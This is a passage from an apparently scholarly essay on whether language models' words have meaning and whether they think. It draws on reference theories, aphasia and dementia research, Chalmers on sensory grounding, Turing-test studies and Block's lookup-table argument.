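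It may not always have this consequence. When a machine at a shop counter prints a ticket with the number 48, the number stands for one customer's place in the queue, although nobody chose it for her, because the shop and its customers had already agreed to treat the numbers this way. Similarly, a user who reads the label and asks a question about Oswin's Keep may be the one who makes it a name. This explanation works less well if a model coins a label in the middle of its chain of thought, where nobody reads it, and uses it several steps later to reach an answer. No person has used the name, yet the model's later steps depend on it still standing for the same thing.

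### Meaning from relations among concepts

Another reply denies that reference is what matters most. Piantadosi and Hill, as Millière and Buckner describe them, point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although it is hard to find anything in the world that they refer to. There are no perpetual motion machines, and they argue that the phrase gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as *energy*, *friction* and *impossible*, which philosophers call its *conceptual role*. People rely on these relations when they write, so their writing is full of evidence about them, and a language model could learn them from text alone. On this view, it is not a problem that a dictionary defines words only with other words.

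The theory was controversial before anyone applied it to language models. If a concept's meaning depends on all its relations to other concepts, then a change anywhere in the network alters every meaning in it, and two people who disagree about anything may never mean quite the same thing by their words. It is also unclear how relations among symbols could determine when a sentence is true. The inhabitants of Putnam's two planets draw the same inferences from "There is water in the glass", but the sentence is true on one planet only if the glass contains H₂O and on the other only if it contains XYZ. Ned Block, the American philosopher who gave the theory one of its standard formulations, was unsure whether a conceptual role *is* a meaning or only one of the things that determine it.

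A further problem for language models is that a conceptual role consists partly in inferences, which the statistical connections a model learns might only imitate. After "It is a perpetual motion machine, so it", a model may give a high probability to "cannot work" without inferring it from the first clause. Block's version also required concepts to link what a creature senses to what it does, and a model that only reads and writes text does not straightforwardly sense or act.

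Whether this reply requires the model to think depends on who draws the inferences. If the people who wrote the text draw them, the model only displays a meaning that already exists, and the theory becomes another version of inheritance. But Piantadosi and Hill think the model itself has learned the inferential roles. A system whose states really play these roles moves from one judgement to another for reasons, or does something very close to it, and this is already thought in the thin sense. So on their account, a model's words have their own meaning only if the model does something like thinking.

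### Inner states that track the world

The remaining reply concerns the states inside a model. Philosophers generally require three things of a representation. It must carry information about something, the system must use it because it carries that information, and it must be capable of being wrong. The third is the hardest to explain. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent *fly or bee*, and it could never be wrong. The usual solution appeals to the state's *function*. Frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so when a bee causes it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

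Training also selects some inner states over others. According to the survey, Butlin worries that training a model to predict the next token rewards a state for helping to predict text, not for getting anything right about the world. If most of the texts a model learns from repeat the same myth about bears, a state that leads the model to repeat the myth will improve its predictions, so training will favor that state even though the myth is false.

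Mollo and Millière agree that training a model to predict text does not seem to give its states the function of tracking the world, but they argue that later training can. When developers train a model on human preferences, they reward it partly for factual accuracy. A state that contributed to a false statement about bears then tends to lose influence, and one that contributed to a true statement tends to gain it. Some states may come to have the function of being right about bears, much as the frog's state has the function of detecting flies. If so, a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and having them would not be enough. The disagreement with Butlin may be fairly narrow, since Mandelkern and Linzen report that he thinks chatbots' words can refer on an externalist view, though those of bare language models cannot.

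The proposal is weakened by the fact that people who rate answers reward what *seems* true to them. If the raters believe the same myth that appears in the texts, training will select states for agreeing with the raters. The argument is stronger where something other than opinion decides the reward, as when developers run a program the model has written and reward the model if the program works. This matters for one of Bender and Koller's cases. They argued that a model trained only on the text of computer programs could not learn to say what a program would do, because the text does not record what happens when the program runs. They conceded that programs containing tests, which list inputs and the correct outputs, would supply some of the missing information. Training that rewards working programs supplies more of it.

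A state can have this kind of function in a system that does not think. Few people would say that the frog *judges* that a fly is in front of it. But Millière and Buckner suggest that the history of a model's words may not be enough to give them a meaning that belongs to the model, and that functions directed at the world may also be needed. Whether the states researchers find inside language models have such functions is partly an empirical question.

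### Thinking without senses

All these replies concern meaning. Even if they succeed, someone might hold that a system without eyes or ears cannot *think*. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states the argument in this way:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

The first premise depends on what counts as a sense. A model receives text, which some people might count as a kind of sensing, and many models now also process images and sound. Chalmers is more interested in the second premise, which he takes to mean that nothing can think unless it can sense now or could sense earlier.

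Chalmers begins with the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in empty space. The man's eyes are covered, no current of air touches him, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed, but not that he had limbs. Chalmers notes that the floating man is not a perfect example, because he has senses he is not using. He therefore imagines a *pure thinker*, which has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. There has probably never been a human being like this. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, was deaf and blind but could touch, taste and smell.

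Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in an artificial pure thinker that judges that one plus one is two and proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. He argues that what we can conceive is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise, and he finds none. It is plausible that the concept *red* depends partly on sense experience, but much less plausible that *two* does. Externalism shows that thoughts about water depend on the thinker's surroundings, but not that all thoughts do. A reader who distrusts arguments from what we can conceive may reply that thinking could turn out to have a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers admits he cannot rule this out, but adds that a being that did everything thinking seems to require would be on a par with a thinker, even if we did not call it one.

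A pure thinker could think about a limited but not trivial range of things. It could have the concepts of logic and arithmetic, as well as the concepts of cause, law, property and truth. It could think "I think, therefore I am", and could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, and probably not *dancing* either. Without perception, it could not think of a perceived object as "that". With no connection to Barack Obama or to water, it could at best think of them by description, as whatever has certain characteristics.

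A pure thinker is comparable to a language model only if it also has language. If it could understand and produce text, it could read that Obama was president from 2009 and came from Hawaii, and so come to think about him, much as people think about those they know only from newspapers. Chalmers relies here on inherited reference. The thinker would still have only a partial grasp of *red*, like someone who knows the whole science of colour but has spent her life in a black and white room.

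Text can also reveal how things in the world are related. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the slides for the talk on which his article is based, Chalmers (2023) imagines a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway. One question is how to get from 8th Street to City Hall, and the answer is three stops downtown on the N, R or W line. A system with no other information could infer very little from this answer. But each further answer rules out some arrangements of stations and lines, and with enough answers, the simplest explanation for them all is a particular map. The map explains the text without being *entailed* by it, just as the hypothesis of an external world explains our experiences without being entailed by them.

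The subway example directly challenges the third premise of Bender and Koller's argument, that form contains too little information for a system to learn what it is about. It shows how a system could infer a good deal of this, though not everything. A network of water pipes might have exactly the same shape as the subway, and the shape alone would not determine which of the two the text describes. The history of the words can help, because people wrote "City Hall" about a place in New York, not a valve. A model might therefore get the structure of the world from patterns in the text and get its reference to particular things from the people who wrote it.

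Translation tests how much a system can learn from form. Bender and Koller acknowledged in 2020 that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if systems trained on separate texts in two languages, without translations, learned to translate as well as systems trained with them. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. Chalmers said in 2023 that language models could already translate well without training on translations, at least between human languages. If so, form contains much more information about meaning than the octopus story suggests, though anyone who denies that the models understand can still give Bender and Koller's answer.

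Chalmers concludes only that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they do not think. This conclusion does not answer the other objections to the claim that they think.

### Where thought comes back in

If Koch or Pepp is right about intentions, words can have meaning through inherited reference even when the system producing them does not think. On the library view, the same is true of words that people already use. Both accounts require thinkers somewhere in the history of the words, but not when the sentence is produced. If Kripke's requirement stands, the model must have at least one kind of intention, and therefore thought. Thought is also required when Lederman and Mahowald explain newly coined names by ascribing intentions, and when Piantadosi and Hill credit a model with inferential roles of its own. Mollo and Millière's appeal to functions falls between these positions,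 since a state may track the world without anything having made a judgement.

The replies that don't appeal to thought can explain why most of what a chatbot writes is about something, so meaningful text is poor evidence that a chatbot thinks. Its use of names that nobody has used before is better evidence, because their meaning has no obvious source in what other people have said.

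## How far language and thought come apart in people

Most people learn to talk and to reason over the same years, so studying them can't show whether they could do either without the other. Strokes, dementia and some genetic disorders can damage one ability far more than the other, so that some people still reason with little language and others talk fluently with much of their reasoning gone. Only cases of the second kind could show that fluent talk requires no thought, but researchers have much better evidence about the first.

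### The language areas of the brain

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue from brain scans and studies of patients that language and thought are separate in adults. The scans concern a set of language areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers locate each person's language areas with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. They compare activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity during a similar but meaningless task, such as reading a list of made-up words like "blunker". The language areas respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to made-up words. This pattern holds for speech, writing and sign language, and the areas are active when people produce sentences as well as when they understand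 them. The areas therefore seem to process words and grammar rather than sounds or mouth movements.

The brain's language areas respond very little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or work out what somebody else believes. These tasks activate other areas, some right beside the language areas. One network responds to many kinds of difficult problems, and another to thinking about other people's minds.

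*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas respond even when people judge events shown in pictures, with no words involved. But two men who had lost most of their language could still make such judgements. A scan can show that an area is active during a task, but to find out whether the task depends on that area, researchers need to study people in whom it no longer works.

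### Arithmetic without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. One of them, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training. None of them could put together a new clause. When they heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and a picture of the lion killing the man, they did no better than chance. Varley and colleagues then gave them arithmetic problems in which order and grouping matter in a similar way, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, or sums with brackets.

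| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives about 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
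| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made mistakes on problems with brackets, but rarely because they ignored the brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right will get 24 instead of 6. S.A. made four mistakes of this kind, P.R. two and S.O. one. The men could also generate new numbers by a rule. In a task that required ever larger numbers below 3, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then raised the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999, and went back to adding digits.

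They were probably not translating the sums into words. S.O. could always write the right numeral for a set of counters, but wrote the right number *word* only 14 per cent of the time. So at least some adults can handle nested structures in arithmetic even when they can no longer handle them in sentences.

All three men had learned arithmetic while they still had language, and Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children to learn it. In other patients, trouble with exact arithmetic and trouble with language tended to go together. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* links poor exact arithmetic to damage in left-hemisphere language regions, and the link disappears once the researchers allow for how severe each person's aphasia is. Language may help many people to calculate, or strokes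 may damage neighbouring areas together. Either explanation is consistent with the three men's ability to calculate with very little grammar.

### Reasoning about other minds

Rosemary Varley also studied whether people with severe aphasia can work out what someone else believes. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes her test of S.A., a retired police officer. He saw that a pill box contained buttons, and had to indicate what another person would think was in it. Because he could not follow the question as a sentence, the researchers first taught him to use two cards, showing him one with a thought bubble and the word "think" while he guessed how many balls were in a bag, and one with the word "really" when he counted them. S.A. made some mistakes about other people's beliefs but scored well above chance. A second patient, M.R., answered all five of his questions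 about beliefs correctly. S.A. also scored in the 84th percentile on a test that involved arranging pictures to tell a sensible story.

*Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a third patient, P.H., who had lost the constructions people use to talk about beliefs, such as the clause after "she thinks that". Some psychologists believe children learn to reason about beliefs by mastering such clauses. P.H. still performed almost perfectly on false-belief tasks, including a wordless one about what one person thinks another person believes.

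Adams describes another experiment, in which people communicate in a way close to Grice's account of what it is to mean something. Two players each have a token on a grid of nine squares. Only the sender knows where both tokens must end up, and can tell the receiver only by moving a token. The receiver has to recognise what the sender is trying to convey. S.T., a man with severe aphasia, succeeded 80 per cent of the time as the sender and 79 per cent as the receiver. So it seems a person can still intend someone to recognise his intention when he can no longer put it into words. This gives some support to Grice's view that such intentions are more basic than language, though S.T. had been able to speak for most of his life.

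Not everyone with aphasia does this well. Boston University Center for Brain Recovery's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* reports on 44 people who took two wordless false-belief tests. Of these, 22 per cent performed poorly on one test and 36 per cent on the other. Poor performance was not significantly linked to the severity of aphasia, which suggests that loss of language was not the cause. However, most of the 44 had only mild symptoms, so a link would have been hard to detect.

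### What the patients may have kept

S.A. and the others still had some language. They could match most spoken words to pictures, and they may have kept some inner speech. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) raise this objection in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*. They found that patients whose main problem is grammar do relatively well on reasoning tests. In their view, the best test of whether reasoning needs language is a rarer group, people who cannot produce meaningful language at all and whose inner speech is probably disordered too. They conclude that severe loss of language goes with impaired reasoning.

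Fedorenko and colleagues would attribute such joint losses to damage that extends beyond the language areas. Their argument needs only a few clear cases of patients who reason well, since these are enough to show that a task can be done without an intact language system. But a case is less clear if the patient can still use words silently. Inner speech is a more plausible explanation of some results than of others, since isolated words seem a poor basis for calculating 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4].

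Another reply depends on what "language" means. Watumull argues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and does not merely express them. He draws on a programme in linguistics, associated with Noam Chomsky, that treats language as fundamentally an inner ability to combine concepts, and speech as secondary. Someone with this view could say that aphasia cuts the inner ability off from words without destroying it. Varley and colleagues left open the possibility that one mechanism handles structure in both sentences and sums, and that their patients could still use it for sums. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the brain areas they study process word meanings and sentence structure, not just speech. If the inner ability survives the loss of both, it is unclear why anyone should call it language.

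Adams counts the patients as evidence for Fodor's language of thought. They show that a person can think without English, but their thinking might use images or some other form unlike a language. The best evidence they offer for Fodor is probably their ability to solve sums with brackets, which requires some way of keeping track of parts within parts.

Even if these men had lost all language, they would show only that thought does not need language. The claim that language does not need thought is separate, and neither follows from the other. A fish can swim without walking, but that doesn't prove that anything can walk without being able to swim. If a language model talks without thinking, it is the reverse of S.A., who could still think after losing much of his language.

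### Fluent speech with damaged thinking

For the opposite pattern, Fedorenko and colleagues cite genetic disorders such as Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, schizophrenia, and brain injuries that impair reasoning but leave language intact. They discuss these cases in only one paragraph, and the cases are harder to interpret than those involving aphasia.

Williams syndrome results from a missing stretch of one chromosome. People with it usually score far below average on intelligence tests and find drawing, building with blocks and handling numbers especially difficult. But many talk readily and have surprisingly large vocabularies. In a well-known example from the psychologist Ursula Bellugi, a teenager with an IQ of 49 drew an unrecognisable elephant but described elephants in vivid, grammatical sentences.

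In 1997, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues questioned whether language in Williams syndrome is really intact. French-speaking people with the syndrome were worse than much younger French children at making other words agree with the gender of made-up nouns. Karmiloff-Smith also objected to treating the syndrome like a stroke. A stroke damages a developed brain, whereas a child with Williams syndrome has a different brain from the start and may learn to produce ordinary sentences in an unusual way. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that any deficits are subtle and that the basic abilities to handle word meanings and build sentences are intact. Either way, the teenager was still thinking, since she knew a good deal about elephants and chose what to say about them, even though her drawing was poor.

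In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described Christopher, whose abilities were even more uneven. He could read, write or converse in more than fifteen languages, but he could not look after himself and easily lost his way. He scored very poorly on nonverbal intelligence tests and failed some tasks that most young schoolchildren pass, such as recognizing that spreading out a row of beads doesn't change how many there are. Smith and Tsimpli took him as evidence that the mind has a separate faculty for language. But his talent was mainly for words and their forms. He tended to translate word by word, and sometimes produced nonsense without appearing to mind. Children also master most of their grammar before they pass the bead test, so speaking grammatically may require no more than a young child's reasoning, which Christopher at least had.

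People with Wernicke's aphasia are poor examples of intact language without thought, although their condition is called a "fluent aphasia". They speak at a normal rate and rhythm, but they use wrong or invented words and understand little of what others say. Listeners often cannot tell what they mean. These patients have not mastered language even in the thin sense, which requires replies that suit the conversation. Baldo and colleagues also use such patients to argue that losing language harms reasoning.

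In dementia, grammar often outlasts other abilities. People with Alzheimer's disease may produce well-formed sentences even when they can no longer remember what happened that morning, though their conversation becomes vague and repetitive. In semantic dementia, a rarer condition, people gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what things are for. They may speak fluently and then ask what a fork is. Early in the disease, though, they can often still calculate and find their way around.

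The most extreme case is probably a woman with severe dementia whom the linguist Harry Whitaker described in 1976. She never spoke spontaneously, but she repeated what other people said to her. She tended to correct grammatical mistakes as she did so, but she repeated nonsense if it was grammatical. So grammar can apparently keep working in someone who shows almost no sign of understanding. However, she could not hold a conversation, and the patients who can hold one have kept much more of their ability to think. None of these people could, without thought, talk sensibly about whatever came up.

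### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied this research to machines in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguish *formal* linguistic competence, command of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional* linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Noticing that "is" should be "are" in "the keys to the cabinet is missing" takes formal competence. Suggesting a look in yesterday's coat pocket also takes functional competence, because it requires knowledge of keys, coats and how people misplace things. Whitaker's patient seems to have kept some formal competence but hardly any functional competence.

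"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" warns against two mistakes. The first is to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking, as people may do when a chatbot writes elegantly. The second is to assume that whatever is bad at thinking must be bad at language, as when a critic sees a model make silly mistakes about everyday objects and concludes that we can learn nothing about grammar from it. The paper judged that models had come close to human formal competence but were still patchy at functional competence, which would probably take more than training on word prediction.

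The first half of this verdict has held up well. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had already done better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the usual standards. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 also wrote grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", which raters found about as meaningless as people's attempts.

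The second half is more out of date. Later models solve much harder problems, though still unreliably. As Mahowald and colleagues expected, developers achieved much of this through further training. But the models often reason better when they write out a chain of thought, which means producing *more* language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, use this to argue against the whole distinction. They accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms to make a verb agree with its noun and to diagnose a patient, but argue that its ability to diagnose patients is not independent of language, because it learned to do so from text.

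This objection is right about where the ability comes from, but the distinction is still needed because a system could have one competence without the other. However, a model isn't necessarily divided the way a brain is. Lupyan's informal tests suggest that base models, which have only learned to predict text, struggle to write truly meaningless sentences. If so, grammar and meaning may be less separate in them than in Whitaker's patient. The separation between networks in human brains is a good reason to test a model's language and reasoning separately, but we can't use it to predict the results.

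Casto, Ivanova, Fedorenko and Kanwisher (2025) propose in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language areas extract only a shallow meaning from a sentence. To understand it deeply, the brain must pass information from these areas to others, including those that handle other people's beliefs, physical events, places and memories. Suppose someone reads that a boy hid his sister's shoes in the oven and that their father then switched it on. The language areas may be enough to work out who hid what. But to see why someone should warn the father, the reader also has to picture the kitchen and realise that he doesn't know the shoes are there.

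Brain scans could test their hypothesis, but the evidence for it is still incomplete. If they are right, the language areas alone wouldn't be enough for a person to understand what she reads. A language model may still have more than a shallow understanding, because a transformer is not a copy of the language areas, and training may have led it to do some of what other brain areas do in people.

### Whether learning a language changes thinking

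Varley's patients learned to think and talk long before their strokes, so their cases are little evidence about whether language helped them develop the ability to think. In 1996 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett speculated that language might change a mind so much that we should not use the same word for minds with and without it. This is compatible with S.A.'s ability to calculate, because language could help build a mind that can later calculate without it.

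Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten collect evidence that supports Dennett. They report that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults who lack number words struggle to represent exact numbers, even when the people around them count and use money. In experiments, people learn a category more easily if it has a name, and have more trouble learning rules if something interferes with their use of language. People with aphasia can find it hard to pick out a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. On this view, a vocabulary contains useful distinctions that earlier generations discovered and that few of us could have invented alone.

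Fedorenko and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same deaf children. They agree that growing up without language does harm, but attribute the harm to losing a major source of information. They stress that such people still learn mathematics and reason about causes, and that the brain's language areas are already separate from those for reasoning in young children. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten reply that separate areas can still influence each other, and that a skill may become separate only as a person gets better at it. They note that vision is not a linguistic process, yet hearing a word can help someone see an object they would otherwise miss.

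Through language, children learn both words, such as "seven", and facts, such as that a week has seven days. Studies of language deprivation cannot easily separate the effects of lacking the words from those of lacking the facts. For exact numbers, language seems to do more than convey information. For most other kinds of thinking, the evidence does not settle whether it does.

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs*, thinks language models support Dennett. His argument goes as follows:

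1. Among artificial systems, only those that developers have trained extensively on natural language reason well across many subjects.
2. The best explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail, and so makes general reasoning feasible.
3. Language may therefore do something similar for people.

He illustrates the second step with a stolen bicycle. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes up about 12 million, most of which record things like the look of the street. There are far fewer plausible next words than next frames, so a network can learn much more about what follows from what by predicting text than by predicting video.

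The first step is an empirical claim about the systems of 2024. Rothschild says it would be refuted, for example, by a system trained only on video that could continue new scenes in ways that showed a grasp of causes, people and numbers, or by a program that could learn unfamiliar games as fast as a person. A video generator that learned from captions would not count, because its training included language. By "reasoning" he means only drawing sensible conclusions, whether or not the system has beliefs, so his argument doesn't by itself show that models think.

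Fedorenko and colleagues point out that languages are well suited to communication. For example, common words tend to be short, and word orders tend to keep related words close together. Rothschild replies that a compact medium is also easier to reason in. Short words are quicker to say, but it is less obvious how they would help someone thinking silently. Some features of language do look more like adaptations to conversation than aids to thought.

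The step from machines to people is the weakest, as Rothschild recognises. Models learn from vastly more text than any child hears, while children also learn by seeing and handling things and may be born with some concepts. He claims only that language makes some reasoning much easier, which is compatible with Fedorenko's claim that no tested form of thinking requires it. Models also learn a language at the same time as they learn from a huge amount of what people have written in it, including proofs, recipes, excuses and court judgments in which people have already done the reasoning. A model trained on as much grammatical nonsense would be exposed to the same language but no arguments. If it reasoned badly, then the reasoning of today's models would come from what people wrote rather than from the language they wrote it in.

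## Conversation without understanding: the lookup table and the Chinese Room

No known patient can converse sensibly on any topic without being able to think, so philosophers have imagined speakers that can. The two best known are Ned Block's lookup table and John Searle's Chinese Room. Both are objections to a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

### Turing's proposal

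Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his criterion was whether the interrogator would then guess wrong as often as before. The commonly quoted figures, five minutes of questions and no more than 70 per cent correct identifications, come from a separate prediction he made about the year 2000.

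Turing's proposal makes more sense as a claim about evidence than as a definition of intelligence, though people have often read it as a definition. He accepted that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and so fail the test, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. In a radio discussion in 1952, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was close enough for his purposes. We credit a stranger on the telephone with thought because of what she says, without examining her brain. Anyone who refuses to do the same for a machine needs a reason, and Block and Searle each offered one.

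### Models that pass short tests

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people in two groups. In each round an interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and then said which was the person. Interrogators who could not tell them apart would pick the machine about half the time. Over 1,023 rounds, they picked it this often:

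| Machine | Students | Paid online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world and mostly answers in fewer than five words. With it, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual people did. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looks for key words. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father.

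Passing a test this short is weak evidence of thought. The median conversation had eight messages, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent of games. Some judged ELIZA human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how human a machine seems, not how intelligent it is. They add that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same round. But writing like a terse teenager may itself make a machine seem more human than a real person.

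The result does not seem to be limited to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, in which the judge's final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The result does depend on the judge, however. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. People had identified the human in 55 per cent of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, did so in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of the text, did so in 89 per cent. These automated judges are newer than the models they detected and may have been trained on such text. A detectable style does not prove that a machine does not think, for the reason Turing gave.

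### Aunt Bertha's table

A longer and harder test would be better evidence, but Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that even perfect performance would not be the same thing as intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

He began by improving the definition he wanted to refute. He removed the judge, because whether something thinks cannot depend on how gullible people are, and allowed his opponents to assume that they could say which replies are sensible. He also counted what a system *could* say, so that the definition would include people who are paralysed or who prefer to act stupid. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He then described a machine that has this capacity:

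1. Programmers list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are a vast number of them, but not infinitely many.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make that party convincing, they choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give.
3. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence.
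4. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, prints the next sentence, and so on.

This machine is intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. If psychologism is true, someone who can talk to a machine but not look inside it may be unable to tell whether it is intelligent.

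Psychologism allows that a thinker may work differently from us. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism rules out only certain processes, such as looking up every reply.

Block rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence really belongs to its programmers. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped to produce it. He compares the lookup table, by contrast, to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block adds that even a table that came into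 existence by cosmic accident, with no one's intelligence to copy, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's lack of intelligence has to do with its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Asking about this morning's news, which the programmers could not have foreseen, might expose a fault in that behaviour. Block answers that they could write the replies of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years but can still think. A harder question for Block is how the programmers would fill the table. If they had to simulate Aunt Bertha's mind in every possible conversation, a good deal of thinking may have taken place before the machine was switched on, though none would take place when it replied.

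### Whether an impossible machine matters

Nobody could build the table. Suppose a language has 50,000 tokens and a conversation runs to 500 of them, which is a few minutes' talk. The number of possible strings is

50,000⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁴⁹.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ sensible strings, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the size of its table depends only on the interrogator's choices. If the interrogator writes half the tokens, the table still needs about 10²⁵⁰ entries.

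Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He also assumed, very generously, that one bit fits into the smallest volume physicists consider meaningful. A store the size of the universe could then hold enough conversations for a 37-second test. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. With a store a mile in radius and a more realistic density, the limit is under six seconds.

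Block had anticipated the complaint and said that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to converse, but it gives no reason to think that an actual machine that converses well is looking up its replies. Similarly, if someone defines gold as whatever passes a jeweller's acid test, a logically possible substance that passes without being gold refutes the definition, but jewellers can still trust the test if no such substance can actually exist. Shieber argues that the Turing test itself can reveal the further conditions that intelligence requires. For instance, if a machine keeps conversing for much longer than 27 seconds, we can conclude that it is doing something other than retrieving stored conversations.

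A program that does something other than retrieve stored replies may still not be thinking. Block suggested that a modest table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and talk past each other. Such a program is a more realistic worry than the full table, especially in a test where a player can get by with replies of fewer than five words.

Daniel Dennett proposed adding to the definition the condition that an intelligent system must avoid an explosion in the number of possibilities it has to search. This excludes the table. Block replied that the condition concedes psychologism, since it concerns what goes on inside the system. He seems right, but Dennett's condition is still useful because it suggests that the size of a system that talks well is evidence about how it works.

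### The argument from compression

A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10²⁰ entries, whereas the multiplication method children learn fits on a page. A small program that always gets the right product has no room to store the answers, so it must use a method that exploits how numbers work. The argument from compression applies the same reasoning to conversation. A small system with the same behaviour as an enormous table must exploit structure in what people say.

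The blogger jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, develops the argument from a puzzle of Dennett's. A wire connects two boxes. One button on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and another button always makes a green light flash. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits down the wire. Scientists can trace every circuit but can't find anything the strings for red have in common. The explanation is that the first box sends English sentences, true ones for one button and false ones for the other, and the second box translates them and checks them against its own store of facts. If someone could predict the colour for new strings, she would most likely have worked this out, because simulating the circuits in her head would be far harder.

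As jacktlab points out, the smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each weight. A model this small cannot have stored all that text, so it must use regularities to predict new text, and jacktlab thinks the most efficient way to predict what people will write is to model what they mean.

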